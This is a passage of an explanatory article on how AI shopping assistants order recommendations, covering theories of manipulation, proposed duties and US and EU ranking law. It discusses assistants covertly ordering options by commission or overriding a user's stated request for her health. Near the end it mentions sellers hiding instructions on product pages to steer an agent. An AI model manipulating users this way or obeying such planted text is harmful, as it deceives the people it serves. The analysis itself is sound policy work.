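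An objection to this account is that people usually consider nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though their targets notice them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Susser and colleagues reply that people who give in knowingly have been coerced or moved by bad reasons, not manipulated. The dispute matters little for the order of a list, which rarely puts open pressure on anyone.

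In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) instead calls an attempt to influence a choice manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. He considers subliminal advertising a clear case and redesigning a website to attract customers to its most expensive products a borderline one.

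Susser and colleagues object that the word "sufficiently" depends on an unstated value judgement about how much reflection people are owed. Barnhill (2016) also questions the definition. Sunstein credits her with raising a difficult kind of case, in which someone uses vivid pictures to change a reaction that never involved deliberation, such as instantly liking a food.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for their choice. The ideal for attention is especially relevant to order, since putting a minor option first in a list can draw attention to it.

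Noggle judges these ideals from the manipulator's point of view, so a salesman who sincerely believes that a bad watch is good doesn't manipulate the customer by praising it. Other philosophers ask whether the customer's resulting attitude is faulty, whatever the salesman thinks. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify manipulation, and says that on this account manipulation requires intentionally influencing the other person's attitudes.

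The accounts give these results for four ways of ordering an answer:

| How the assistant chose the order | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty attitudes (Noggle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the battery life the user asked for | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| By commission, without saying so | Manipulative | Borderline, worse if the commission is hidden on purpose | Manipulative if the company thinks another watch is better |
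| By accident, from the order of the search results | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| For the user's health, against her stated wish and without saying so | Manipulative | Manipulative to some degree | Manipulative if it is meant to give her a false belief |

### Ordering by the user's own criterion

When a runner asks for watches with the longest battery life and gets a list sorted by battery life, she knows why the first watch is first. The order helps her compare the watches and draws her attention to the feature she cares about. A wrong battery figure could still mislead her, but that would be an error rather than manipulation.

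The result can change if the company adds a second rule she doesn't know about. Suppose two watches both last 30 hours, and the software breaks the tie in favour of the one with the higher commission. The list still follows her criterion, and either watch would suit her. For Susser and colleagues, the tie-break could still be a hidden influence, because she would assume it had nothing to do with money. It would do her little harm, but it could matter a great deal to the other watch's maker.

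### Ordering by commission

An order based on undisclosed commissions closely resembles the bribe for the cigarette warnings. The runner sees the list and knows that its order may affect her, but she is wrong about its purpose. She couldn't easily find out by asking, either, because the models in the hotel tests almost never mentioned position in their explanations. Susser and colleagues would therefore have good grounds to call this order manipulative.

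Sunstein's test gives a less definite answer. If the assistant describes all five watches fairly, the runner has everything she needs to compare them, and the order only makes it slightly easier to pick the first. That is close to his borderline case of the redesigned website. But he also says that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often a sign of manipulation, and a runner who learns about the commission may well feel betrayed. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, which summarises his later book, Sunstein describes manipulation as trickery that can include hiding crucial information, and the commission is probably crucial to someone deciding how far to trust the order.

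For Noggle, it matters what the company believes. If it thinks watch B is better but puts watch A first so that the runner will think A is best, it is trying to give her a false belief. It isn't doing that if it sincerely thinks the watch with the highest commission is also the best. Susser and colleagues could still object in that case, because an influence can be hidden even when it leads to a good choice. Their account seems closer to how the runner would see it, since she may be glad to have a good watch and still resent that the company let her think the order was purely advice.

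If the assistant clearly discloses that it lists the watches by how much the company earns from them, the influence is no longer hidden and the runner has no reason to take first place as a recommendation. A disclosure label helps less if people overlook it, as many of the e-book readers may have done.

Personalised ordering would make the case worse. Susser and colleagues worry more about influences that target an individual's weaknesses, and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) includes targeting in its definition of online manipulation. A cafeteria shows everyone the same line, but an assistant that remembers past conversations could learn that one runner always picks the first option late at night, and list its most profitable watch first at that time.

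### Ordering by accident

If an assistant lists watch A first only because the search engine returned it first, nobody is trying to influence the runner. Susser and colleagues explicitly exclude accidental influences from manipulation, Sunstein's definition concerns attempts to influence people, and Noggle's requires an intention. Yet the runner may buy the same watch she would have bought from a list sorted by commission.

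Software can also produce an order that looks manipulative without anyone planning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever produces more purchases or votes. An assistant using such an algorithm might learn to list expensive watches first for people who seem to be in a hurry. People would probably call that order manipulative if an employee had chosen it.

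Some philosophers deal with such cases by loosening the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether his method shows people good reasons for what he wants them to do. The encyclopedia also suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in this way. On either view, a company that rewards its system for sales without checking how the system gets them could be manipulating its users.

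Stretching the concept of manipulation to cover accidental orderings has a disadvantage, because it puts carelessness in the same category as a deliberate trick. Most of the argument about responsibility doesn't need the broader concept. A company that knows about an accidental ordering is responsible for it whether or not it counts as manipulation. If nobody knew or could reasonably have known, the company is much less to blame, though it still has a reason to fix the problem once someone finds it.

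### Ordering for the user's health

After her marathon, the runner asks for the richest chocolate desserts nearby. The assistant earns nothing from her choice, but it is programmed to favour healthier food, so it puts a café with a light fruit mousse first and doesn't tell her why.

Susser and colleagues describe a similar case. A person agrees that she shouldn't drink that evening, and her friends secretly plan to discourage her by posting articles about the calories in alcohol. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation even though it leads her to a choice she considers better. The runner has a stronger complaint, because she never agreed that she should avoid rich desserts.

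On Noggle's account, whether the order manipulates her depends on which of her attitudes the assistant's designers are trying to change. If they think she wants too much sugar, making her want the mousse would bring her desire closer to what they consider ideal, so it would not be manipulation. But because she asked for the richest dessert, the order may also make her falsely believe that the mousse is the richest. If the designers are relying on that belief, they are manipulating her, even if they have good reasons.

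Sunstein's work supports both sides. With Thaler, he asked whether anyone would object to putting fruit before the desserts in a school cafeteria, since the children can still take a dessert. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he acknowledges that manipulation can benefit people, such as a smoker who desperately wants to quit. The runner's case is different because she asked for something specific and the assistant gave her something else without telling her, whereas the children hadn't asked for anything and the smoker wants the result. She can still scroll down to the chocolate cake, but that doesn't help much if she thinks she has already found the richest dessert.

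Another difficulty with using order for someone's own good is that paternalistic nudges rely on the same mental mechanisms that cause the flawed choices they aim to correct, as Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. The fruit mousse gains from first place only if some people choose what comes first without comparing it with the rest. If the assistant instead told the runner how much sugar each dessert contained, it would give her a reason to choose the mousse, and she could reject that reason.

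Sunstein thinks hidden influence is easiest to defend when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person's welfare. An assistant may know how much sugar is in a cake, but not that the person choosing it is a runner who has eaten carefully for four months and promised herself one slice after a race.

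## Duties proposed for AI recommendations, tested on cases

The runner asked the assistant to list the desserts from richest to lightest, and she would have got her chocolate cake if it had done so and told her. Legal scholars and search researchers have proposed duties of this kind for companies that build recommendation systems. Each duty has a good reason behind it, but some of them conflict, and there is little evidence about how well they work.

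### Ordering by the user's criterion

Zac and Gal call for transparency about the criteria behind AI recommendations. Under that duty, the runner's assistant would rank watches by what she asked for and state its rule, such as "longest battery life first", so that she doesn't assume the first watch is the best overall.

This is easy when the criterion is a number, because ordinary software can sort watches by hours of battery life. It's harder when she asks for the best watch for a marathon. The assistant may list battery life as its first criterion and weight as its second, but a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer, as the hotel tests showed. To make the stated rule true, the company could have the model collect the facts and use ordinary software to sort the watches.

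### Disclosing payment and separating advice from sales

OpenAI already promises to label the ads in ChatGPT. A broader disclosure duty would also cover commissions, which can change the order of recommendations without adding anything that looks like an ad. The runner needs to know who profits from her choice so she can decide how far to trust the first suggestion.

The evidence that disclosure protects people is weak. Labels did not significantly reduce the share of readers who chose a promoted e-book, and a bank's chatbot was no less influential when people knew the bank had an interest in their choice.

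Vague wording could make disclosure even less useful. The runner can't tell from "We may earn a commission" whether the commission changed the order. A better disclosure would be "Watch A is first because its maker pays us the most. Watch C has the longest battery life." Few companies would want to publish that, and some might change the order to avoid it. The duty could then help even people who never read disclosures, though this is a guess about how companies would react.

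Separating recommending from selling would remove the conflict of interest rather than just disclose it. Zac and Gal worry that chatbots blur the two, but they don't propose a law to separate them. A strict law could forbid any company that recommends products from selling them or taking commissions. It would end Amazon's Rufus, even though its users know they are in Amazon's shop, and would remove one way to fund free assistants.

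A milder rule would let a company do both but keep commission data away from the software that ranks products, so that commissions couldn't directly affect the ranking. The software's designers could still pick criteria that suit the company's partners, for example by favouring watches with complete product data when partners are the ones who supply it.

Zac and Gal also suggest limits on price steering. Under such a limit, an assistant might need a stated reason to bring up a $240 watch when the runner has asked for one under $200. They found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in shopping conversations with moderate accuracy, so a regulator could screen conversations automatically. Screening would be less effective at detecting a biased order, because a single answer rarely shows why one watch came first.

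### One answer or several

Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020), in *The dilemma of the direct answer*, accept that users seem to prefer direct answers to lists of sources, but argue that moving from lists to answers has greater drawbacks than it first appears to. The paper's title is their name for this trade-off.

The user saves time but loses some of her chance to notice a mistake or find out what else exists, and she can't easily avoid that loss without giving up the time saved. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023), an analysis of what searching requires of people, points out that the time saved disappears if she has to check every answer. In the SUV experiment, the AI tool saved people 1.8 minutes per choice, so two minutes of checking would have more than cancelled the gain.

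The main argument for offering alternatives is that people learn from seeing a list. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) give the example of an American who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that the right number depends on her hospital or insurance plan. A list of results names several health organisations, so she may realise that she needs her own insurer's number. An answer with only one number doesn't give her that hint.

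Their mattress example is closer to the runner's problem. Someone buying a mattress may not know what one should cost or which features matter. Browsing teaches her both, and she can then ask a more precise question. Shah and Bender draw on an older distinction between *specification*, in which a person can say what she wants, and *recognition*, in which she knows it when she sees it. In the event experiment, people had to specify what they wanted to the chatbot but could recognize it in the menus.

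*Situating Search* is an argument, not an experiment, and it appeared before ChatGPT. Some of its technical objections apply less to assistants that search the web and link to what they find. *Situating Search* also acknowledges that lists have faults. In another of its examples, a tenant asks who can help her avoid eviction, and the matching websites include predatory organisations as well as charities and government offices. An assistant that left out the predatory ones would help her. She needs a range of real options, and a short, well-chosen answer may provide that better than a page of links.

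A single answer is often better, though. If the runner asks how tall Mount Fuji is, a second figure would only confuse her. If she is listening while she runs, she can't scan a list. *Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load*, a study from Delft University of Technology, found that people preferred spoken answers from one source to those from several. The finding is about preference rather than accuracy, and an answer from one source may still name several products.

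Giving one answer also makes sense when the options differ too little to be worth comparing, as with two brands of safety pin. It is riskier when an error could do serious harm, even if the question sounds like a simple lookup. Shah and Bender repeat an example from earlier research in which someone taking the painkiller OxyContin asks how many drinks he can have that evening. One answer is enough for him, but it must be correct and come with a source he can check.

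### Saying how close the runners-up are

In 2021, Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with "Kannada", a language that about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender argue that a search system should challenge the assumption in such a question, because answering it implies that the assumption is true. The question "Which running watch is best?" also assumes that one watch is best, and an assistant that names only Garmin implies that this is true, even though several watches may be about equally good.

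The AI could correct this in one sentence: "Coros is about as good for you and costs $40 less." The runner would then know that the two are worth comparing and that either is a reasonable choice. The SUV experiments offer related evidence, since marking doubtful measurements led more people to ask a follow-up question.

It is hard to tell how close the options are. Scores of 8.1 and 8.0 look precise, but order bias could reverse them. The company could instead run the comparison 20 times with the options shuffled and report that the model picked Garmin 11 times and Coros nine. This would show how firm the model's preference is, but not whether it is right, and would take 20 times as much computing.

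### Asking before narrowing

The runner can skip unsuitable watches on a search page, but with an assistant she has to rule them out in her question. *ConSearcher* (2026) describes this as moving the work of filtering from browsing results to wording the query, and concludes that future systems should help users express what they need.

A clarifying question is one way to help. *Conversational Search* (2020), a report from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, gives the example of a customer who says she wants to buy running shoes. The system could repeat the request back to her, ask what she had in mind, or ask whether she wants shoes for cross fitness, road or trail. Only the last reply would teach her something, because it tells her that shoes differ by use.

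In the same report, Hamed Zamani of Microsoft explains that search engines handle an ambiguous query by mixing results for its different meanings. Small screens and voice assistants have no room for that, so he proposes that they ask clarifying questions. A question can therefore serve the same purpose as a list of alternatives. If 60% of people who ask for running shoes want road shoes and 40% want trail shoes, recommending only a pair of road shoes fails 40% of them. Recommending one pair of each kind, or asking which kind they want, would cover everyone.

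Asking questions becomes more efficient than listing options as the number of relevant features grows. If shoes come in two types, three widths and three levels of cushioning, the assistant would have to name 18 pairs to cover every combination, but it could instead ask three questions.

But each question delays the recommendation, and some people will give up or say anything to get past the questions. Questions can also steer people. "Would you like a basic watch or one that will really support your training?" collects almost no information and makes the cheaper watch sound inadequate.

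### Two equally good hotels

Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant about two hotels that are equally good and cost the same. Ten per cent book whichever hotel comes first, and the other 90,000 split evenly. If hotel A always comes first, it gets 10,000 + 45,000 = 55,000 bookings, and hotel B gets 45,000. If the assistant randomises the order for each person, each hotel gets about 50,000.

| | Hotel A always first | Random order |
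|---|---|---|
| Bookings for hotel A | 55,000 | 50,000 |
| Bookings for hotel B | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| People who book whichever hotel comes first | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Randomising the order is fair to hotel B, which had been losing bookings for no good reason. But order still decides which hotel 10,000 people book, since each of them would have booked the other one if it had been listed first. Fairness to sellers and protection of users are therefore separate duties, because an assistant can treat sellers fairly without making any user less dependent on the order in which it lists options.

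In a true tie, those 10,000 people lose nothing. But most ties are ties only on average. Suppose hotel A is quieter and hotel B is nearer the station, and half of these people would prefer A and half would prefer B if they compared them. If A is always listed first, the 5,000 who would prefer B book the wrong hotel. If the order is random, about 2,500 people who would prefer A book B and about 2,500 who would prefer B book A, so the total is still about 5,000. The AI could reduce that number by asking each person whether she cares more about quiet or being near the station, or by stating that difference in the first sentence of its answer.

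Randomising could even make single answers fair to sellers. If the assistant names only one of the two hotels to each user, chosen at random, and everyone accepts it, each hotel gets about 50,000 bookings. A regulator who looked only at sales would find nothing wrong, even though no user saw both hotels.

### A clear best watch

Now suppose one watch is cheaper, lighter and longer-lasting than the only other one that meets the runner's needs. If 10% of 100,000 buyers take whichever watch is listed first and everyone else finds the better one, a random order, which gives sellers equal exposure, would leave about 5,000 people with the worse watch, while always listing the better one first would leave none. The maker of the worse watch has no good reason to complain about coming second, provided the assistant applies the same standard to both.

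The duty to offer alternatives is also less useful here. Shah and Bender say that a system which answers questions has the same responsibility as journalists to avoid "false balance", in which a fringe idea appears beside a well-supported one as if they were equals. An assistant could make a similar mistake with products by adding three inferior watches to look balanced. It would do better to name one watch and say, "Of the watches I found under $300, none beats it on price, weight or battery life." This tells the runner how the watch compares and which ones the assistant considered.

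Disclosure could harm the runner if the best watch also pays the highest commission, because a prominent notice might lead her to buy a worse one. Hiding the commission isn't a good solution, because a company with a bad recommendation could make the same excuse. The assistant can put the disclosure next to the comparison, so she can see that the watch would have come first even without the payment.

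### A user who says "just pick one"

After reading about four watches, the runner types "just pick one". Offering her more alternatives or asking another question would ignore her request. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, defends people who want someone else to choose. They may have little attention to spare or know that they lack information, and they may reasonably want someone they trust to decide. He argues that an institution that insists they choose for themselves may be acting paternalistically, because it overrides their wish not to.

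Sunstein thinks the right approach depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. Suppose the runner would pay $15 to avoid another half-hour of comparing watches. Comparing them would give her a 20% chance of finding one worth $40 more to her than the assistant's pick. The expected gain is $8, which is less than $15, so she should let the assistant choose.

If the assistant picks by commission, the shopper's chance of finding a better watch might be 60%. The expected gain from comparing would then be $24, and she should compare watches herself. But she can't tell from the answer whether the assistant picks by commission. The less she checks, the more she depends on the company's reasons for its pick, so disclosing payment matters more once she has delegated the choice.

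A question may still be worth asking if the wrong pick would be useless. For example, she can say in five seconds whether the watch has to work with an iPhone. The AI can wait to ask whether she prefers grey or black.

An assistant could go further and correct the runner's habits. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) describes AI-powered "choice engines", which the law might authorise or require, to help consumers overcome poor information and behavioural biases. Both can lead people to impose costs on their future selves, which Sunstein calls *internalities*. If the runner always buys the watch with the brightest screen and later regrets its short battery life, a choice engine could list a watch with a longer battery life first and still offer the bright one.

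That would put her interest in conflict with the criterion she stated. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom because they care about different things, and in *Liberal AI* (2026) he argues that personalisation can help choice engines respect that freedom. He also warns there that self-interested actors could use the same engines to exploit people's biases, and says that legal safeguards are necessary. For example, an engine that has detected her weakness for bright screens could just as easily use it to sell her one.

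Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* raises a different objection, that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Someone whose assistant has been right 20 times has little reason to look at the other options on the 21st. That isn't necessarily bad, since people rely on good doctors in much the same way. It becomes a problem if the company behind the assistant changes how it earns money and the user keeps trusting recommendations that no longer deserve it.

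### Acting in the user's interest as a fiduciary

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another person's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries". As Khan and Pozen (2019) summarise his argument in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, the law imposes special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on doctors, lawyers and accountants, and should also impose them on companies such as Facebook and Google that profit from their users' personal data.

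Balkin's proposal is about data. Zac and Gal suggest similar duties for AI intermediaries, which would have to put users' interests before those of advertisers or platforms. For a company that recommends watches, care could mean testing its model for order bias and fixing any it finds. Confidentiality could mean not telling a watch brand that the runner has just signed up for a marathon. Loyalty would rule out listing a worse watch first because it earns the company more.

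A general duty of loyalty covers tricks that no specific rule prohibits. A company that shortened its answers because shorter ones sell more ads would breach that duty even if it labelled every ad correctly. But the duty is vague, so a court would have to decide whether a cheaper watch or a more durable one was in the runner's interest.

Khan and Pozen have more basic objections. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes and tries to answer a passage in which they write that Balkin's model could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms. They argue that even this would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, undermine the basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. For example, if a company earns an extra $10 million a year by listing watches by commission, ranking them by what is best for users would cost its shareholders that money.

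This conflict seems manageable if the duty is a law. Directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits, such as those on pollution, and shareholders can't expect them to earn $10 million illegally. The objection is stronger if the duty is vague, because directors who must serve both users and shareholders will be tempted to decide every doubtful case in favour of shareholders. It is also strong if the company depends almost entirely on advertising. Unlike most lawyers' clients, the user of a free assistant pays nothing, and real loyalty to her might require a different business model.

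Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary model makes people complacent about the power of large platforms and leads them to give up on stronger public regulation. In the two-hotel case, an assistant that always lists hotel A first is perfectly loyal to its users if the hotels are equally good, yet it moves 5,000 bookings away from hotel B compared with a random order. Hotel B isn't the assistant's client, so a duty of loyalty to users doesn't protect it. That protection would have to come from competition law or from rules on how platforms treat sellers. This is a good argument against relying on fiduciary duties alone, but it doesn't count against having them.

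### A mortgage with conflicting criteria

A woman who wants to borrow $300,000 asks an assistant for the best mortgage. It finds three, with invented interest rates:

| Mortgage | First monthly payment | Total interest | Later payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years, fixed at 6.5% | $1,896 | About $383,000 | Stay the same |
| 15 years, fixed at 5.75% | $2,491 | About $148,000 | Stay the same |
| 30 years, 5.75% for five years, then variable | $1,751 | Unknown | May rise or fall |

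Sorting by initial payment puts the variable loan first, and sorting by total interest puts the 15-year loan first among the fixed loans. The 30-year fixed loan is the best choice if she needs a payment that never changes and can't afford $2,491. The assistant can't tell from the word "best" which of these she means, so a single answer would make the most important decision for her without telling her there was a decision to make.

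Suppose she asks for the lowest monthly payment. The assistant can list the variable loan first and truthfully say that it followed her criterion. But if the rate goes up to 8% after five years, her payment will rise to about $2,148, well above the payment on the 30-year fixed loan. As Shah and Bender note, people don't know what they don't know, and she may never have heard that a mortgage payment can change. Following her criterion would serve her badly unless the assistant also told her what the criterion leaves out.

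Telling her how close the other loans came to the recommended one doesn't help much either, because no single score can combine a payment she can afford with a risk she may not want. Telling her what would change the recommendation would be more useful. For instance, if she expects to sell the house within five years, the variable loan costs less than the 30-year fixed one, and the later rate doesn't matter to her.

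If she replies "just pick one", the assistant has better reason to hold off than it did with the watch. On Sunstein's test, a few minutes of questions are a small burden next to an error that could cost her thousands of dollars. The assistant could ask how long she plans to stay and how large a payment she could manage in a bad year, and then pick. If she refuses to answer, it could still tell her which loan carries the least risk of a rising payment and how much she would have to earn to afford it.

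Commissions are also a bigger problem for loans than for watches. A lender could offer $3,000 for a loan, far more than a watchmaker could pay for one sale. Even a borrower who knows about the commission can't easily tell whether it influenced the advice. Ranking loans without regard to commission would protect her better than a label disclosing it.

A loyal assistant would also need to know the borrower's income, savings and job security. A lender could use the same facts to judge how urgently she needs the loan and how high a rate she might accept, so she can safely share them only with a company that owes her confidentiality as well as loyalty.

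## What the law requires of rankings and recommendations

Most existing laws on rankings require companies to explain how they rank options, disclose who paid for placement, or stop favouring their own products. These requirements are weaker than a fiduciary's duty to put clients' interests first, which a company that runs an AI assistant doesn't generally owe its users. Lawmakers wrote most of them for lists, so it is often unclear how they apply to a chatbot that writes a paragraph or names one product.

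### Airline reservation systems

In the early 1980s, travel agents in the United States looked up flights on computer reservation systems owned by airlines, such as American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. When an agent typed in a route, the system displayed flights one screen at a time, often with the owner's first. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that this advantage was the competitive reason for building Sabre.

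Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 that travel agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen of flights. That figure explains why airlines cared so much about which flights appeared there, but, like search engines' click records, it doesn't separate the effect of order from the quality of the options.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, first imposed rules on computer reservation systems in November 1984, according to the Department of Justice. The law firm Sheppard Mullin writes that the government acted after learning that the systems' owners were biasing displays in their own favour. The rules banned using an airline's identity to rank its flights. They also required owners to disclose the ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. This is more than OpenAI discloses about ChatGPT's product results, for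 which it names the factors but not their weights.

A system could still favour large airlines without using their names. Suppose a traveller can fly from Denver to Lisbon in 11 hours by changing planes within one airline, or in nine hours by changing to another airline. Software that puts all single-airline connections first would list the slower trip above the faster one. Large airlines gain most from this because they can offer more connections of their own. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) therefore required every system to offer at least one display that did not automatically put single-airline connections first.

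The owners also earned a fee from other airlines for each booking. The 1984 rules stopped them from charging some airlines more than others, but they could still charge everyone a high fee.

By 2003 airlines had sold their stakes in the computer reservations systems, and the Justice Department thought the systems were losing market power. It warned that the authorities should closely examine any attempt by airlines to buy new stakes. In January 2004, the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules immediately and kept the ban on biased displays only until 31 July. The argument for deregulation was based largely on ownership and competition, not on evidence that display order no longer affected choices. That argument would be weaker for an AI assistant whose owner sells some of the products it recommends.

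The current US rule on flight displays, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires disclosure instead. If a system favours certain airlines based on their identity, it must display a clear notice at the top of each set of results that the flights are not in neutral order and that some airlines get preferential treatment. Travellers learn more from this notice than they would from the word "Sponsored", because it describes the ordering of the whole list.

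### What counts as a ranking in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading consumers, defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology a company uses to present them. This definition seems to cover prose. If a chatbot describes four watches and gives the first the longest and warmest description, that watch is more prominent than the others.

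A single recommendation is harder to classify as a ranking. One could argue that it gives the recommended watch all the prominence and the others none, or that an answer with one product doesn't rank anything. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest digital companies, avoids this problem because its definition of ranking applies even if a company presents only one result.

Two EU duties depend on these definitions, and the first is to explain the ranking. Under the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, marketplaces and search engines must describe the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those parameters. They don't have to publish their algorithms, so a company might comply with a fairly general description. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive imposes a similar duty on services that let consumers search for products from several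 sellers, but it exempts search engines because the 2019 regulation already covers them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation as part of a plan to simplify EU digital law. Repealing it while keeping the directive's exemption would leave search engines with neither duty. This could affect ChatGPT, which the Commission now treats as a search engine under another law.

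The other duty is to disclose payment. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher ranking, so an authority doesn't need to prove that the payment changed anyone's decision. When a runner asks ChatGPT to recommend a watch and it searches the web, her question looks very much like a search query. It's less clear that the ban applies if the model answers from what it learned in training.

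### Google Shopping and the ban on self-preference

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service a prominent place in its search results while demoting rival services. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page of results.

The Commission found that the ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and that the first result alone received about 35%. The first result on the second page received about 1%. These figures have the same weakness as the airline bookings. The Commission also found that moving the same result from first to third place cut its clicks by about half, which is much better evidence of a position effect.

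The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. The case concerned a dominant company's conduct in a particular market, so the ruling doesn't necessarily mean that every company must rank its rivals fairly. The evidence was also about clicks on long pages of links rather than choices from a short answer.

The Digital Markets Act later turned the principle into a general rule for companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", including Google for its search engine. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Commission doesn't have to prove each time that the conduct harmed competition.

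Google sells its own watch, the Pixel Watch. If an AI Overview named only that watch because Google makes it, the self-preference rule would probably apply, since a single result counts as a ranking. Google could still name the Pixel Watch if it was the best when judged by the same criteria as every other watch. OpenAI would have to follow this rule only if the Commission designated it a gatekeeper too.

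### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional obligations that come with the designation.

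It had been unclear whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine, because it writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the decision that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users. The Act's definition supports this view, since a search engine can return results "in any format". Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* reported that it was also undecided whether to treat live search as a separate service or as part of ChatGPT.

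The category affects what OpenAI must do for the runner. The Act's main transparency rule for recommender systems requires online platforms to explain the parameters behind their suggestions and any options for changing them. That rule doesn't mention search engines, but very large search engines that use recommender systems must offer a version that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict things such as someone's preferences or behaviour.

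The Act's definition of a recommender system covers suggesting specific information as well as ranking it, so recommending one watch could qualify. The definition refers to systems that platforms use, so it is not entirely clear how it applies to a search engine. If the rule does apply to ChatGPT's recommendations, the runner could ask for a watch without an old remark about her budget affecting the answer. Any order bias in the model would remain, and the answer could still name only one watch.

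Very large search engines must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to consumer protection. To do this, OpenAI could test whether input order changes ChatGPT's recommendations, but the Act doesn't specifically require that test. OpenAI would also have to keep a public archive of any ads it shows in the EU, including who paid for them. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

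On their wording, the EU's current rules reach AI answers as follows:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Several products in prose | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking parameters | Marketplaces, search engines and some other search services | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Disclose paid results | Companies that show search results to consumers | Probably covered | Covered if it is a paid advertisement in a search result |
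| Don't favour your own products | Gatekeepers | Covered | Covered |
| Offer recommendations without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines | Probably covered | Probably covered |

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposed regulation, the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would keep the directive's general rules and its list of banned practices, and add new ones for digital services. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that it was still a proposal in early December. Its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

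The proposed Digital Fairness Act includes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer law covers. The new ban would apply to any trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

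One practice on the new blacklist is especially relevant to single answers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes a ban on creating the false impression that consumers have no alternative to the most prominent option. An assistant could break this rule by writing "only this watch meets your needs" when three others also do. Naming one watch without such a claim probably wouldn't break it, since most people know that other watches exist.

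The most detailed provisions on AI concern software that can make contracts for a consumer. When the runner first used a shopping agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases (such as those above a price she sets), or none. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract, or had a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to tell her and ask for confirmation whatever setting she had chosen.

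William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) calls this "a duty of loyalty" written as a product specification. That seems too generous, because the agent could still propose a worse watch, which a loyal agent wouldn't do, as long as it disclosed the payment and the runner agreed. The rule could change which businesses succeed, though, because an agent that earns commissions would keep interrupting users to get their agreement, while one funded by subscriptions could buy without asking.

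The proposal leaves open two questions that determine how far the rule extends. The first is whether a commission paid only after a sale, which is how many websites earn money, would count as payment for *proposing* a contract. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the law firm Bristows has raised this doubt. If it didn't count, the most common way of paying for recommendations might escape this part of the rule, though it could still create a conflict of interest. The second is whether a shop's own assistant has a conflict of interest when it proposes the shop's products. If so, the assistant would have to ask the customer before every purchase from the shop's catalogue.

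William Fry also points out that the ban on manipulative design concerns consumers and does not address sellers who manipulate the agent. A watch seller might hide instructions on its product page telling the agent to choose its watch. Whether the general rules cover this would depend on whether the agent's decision counts as the runner's own.

### Google's rankings in the UK

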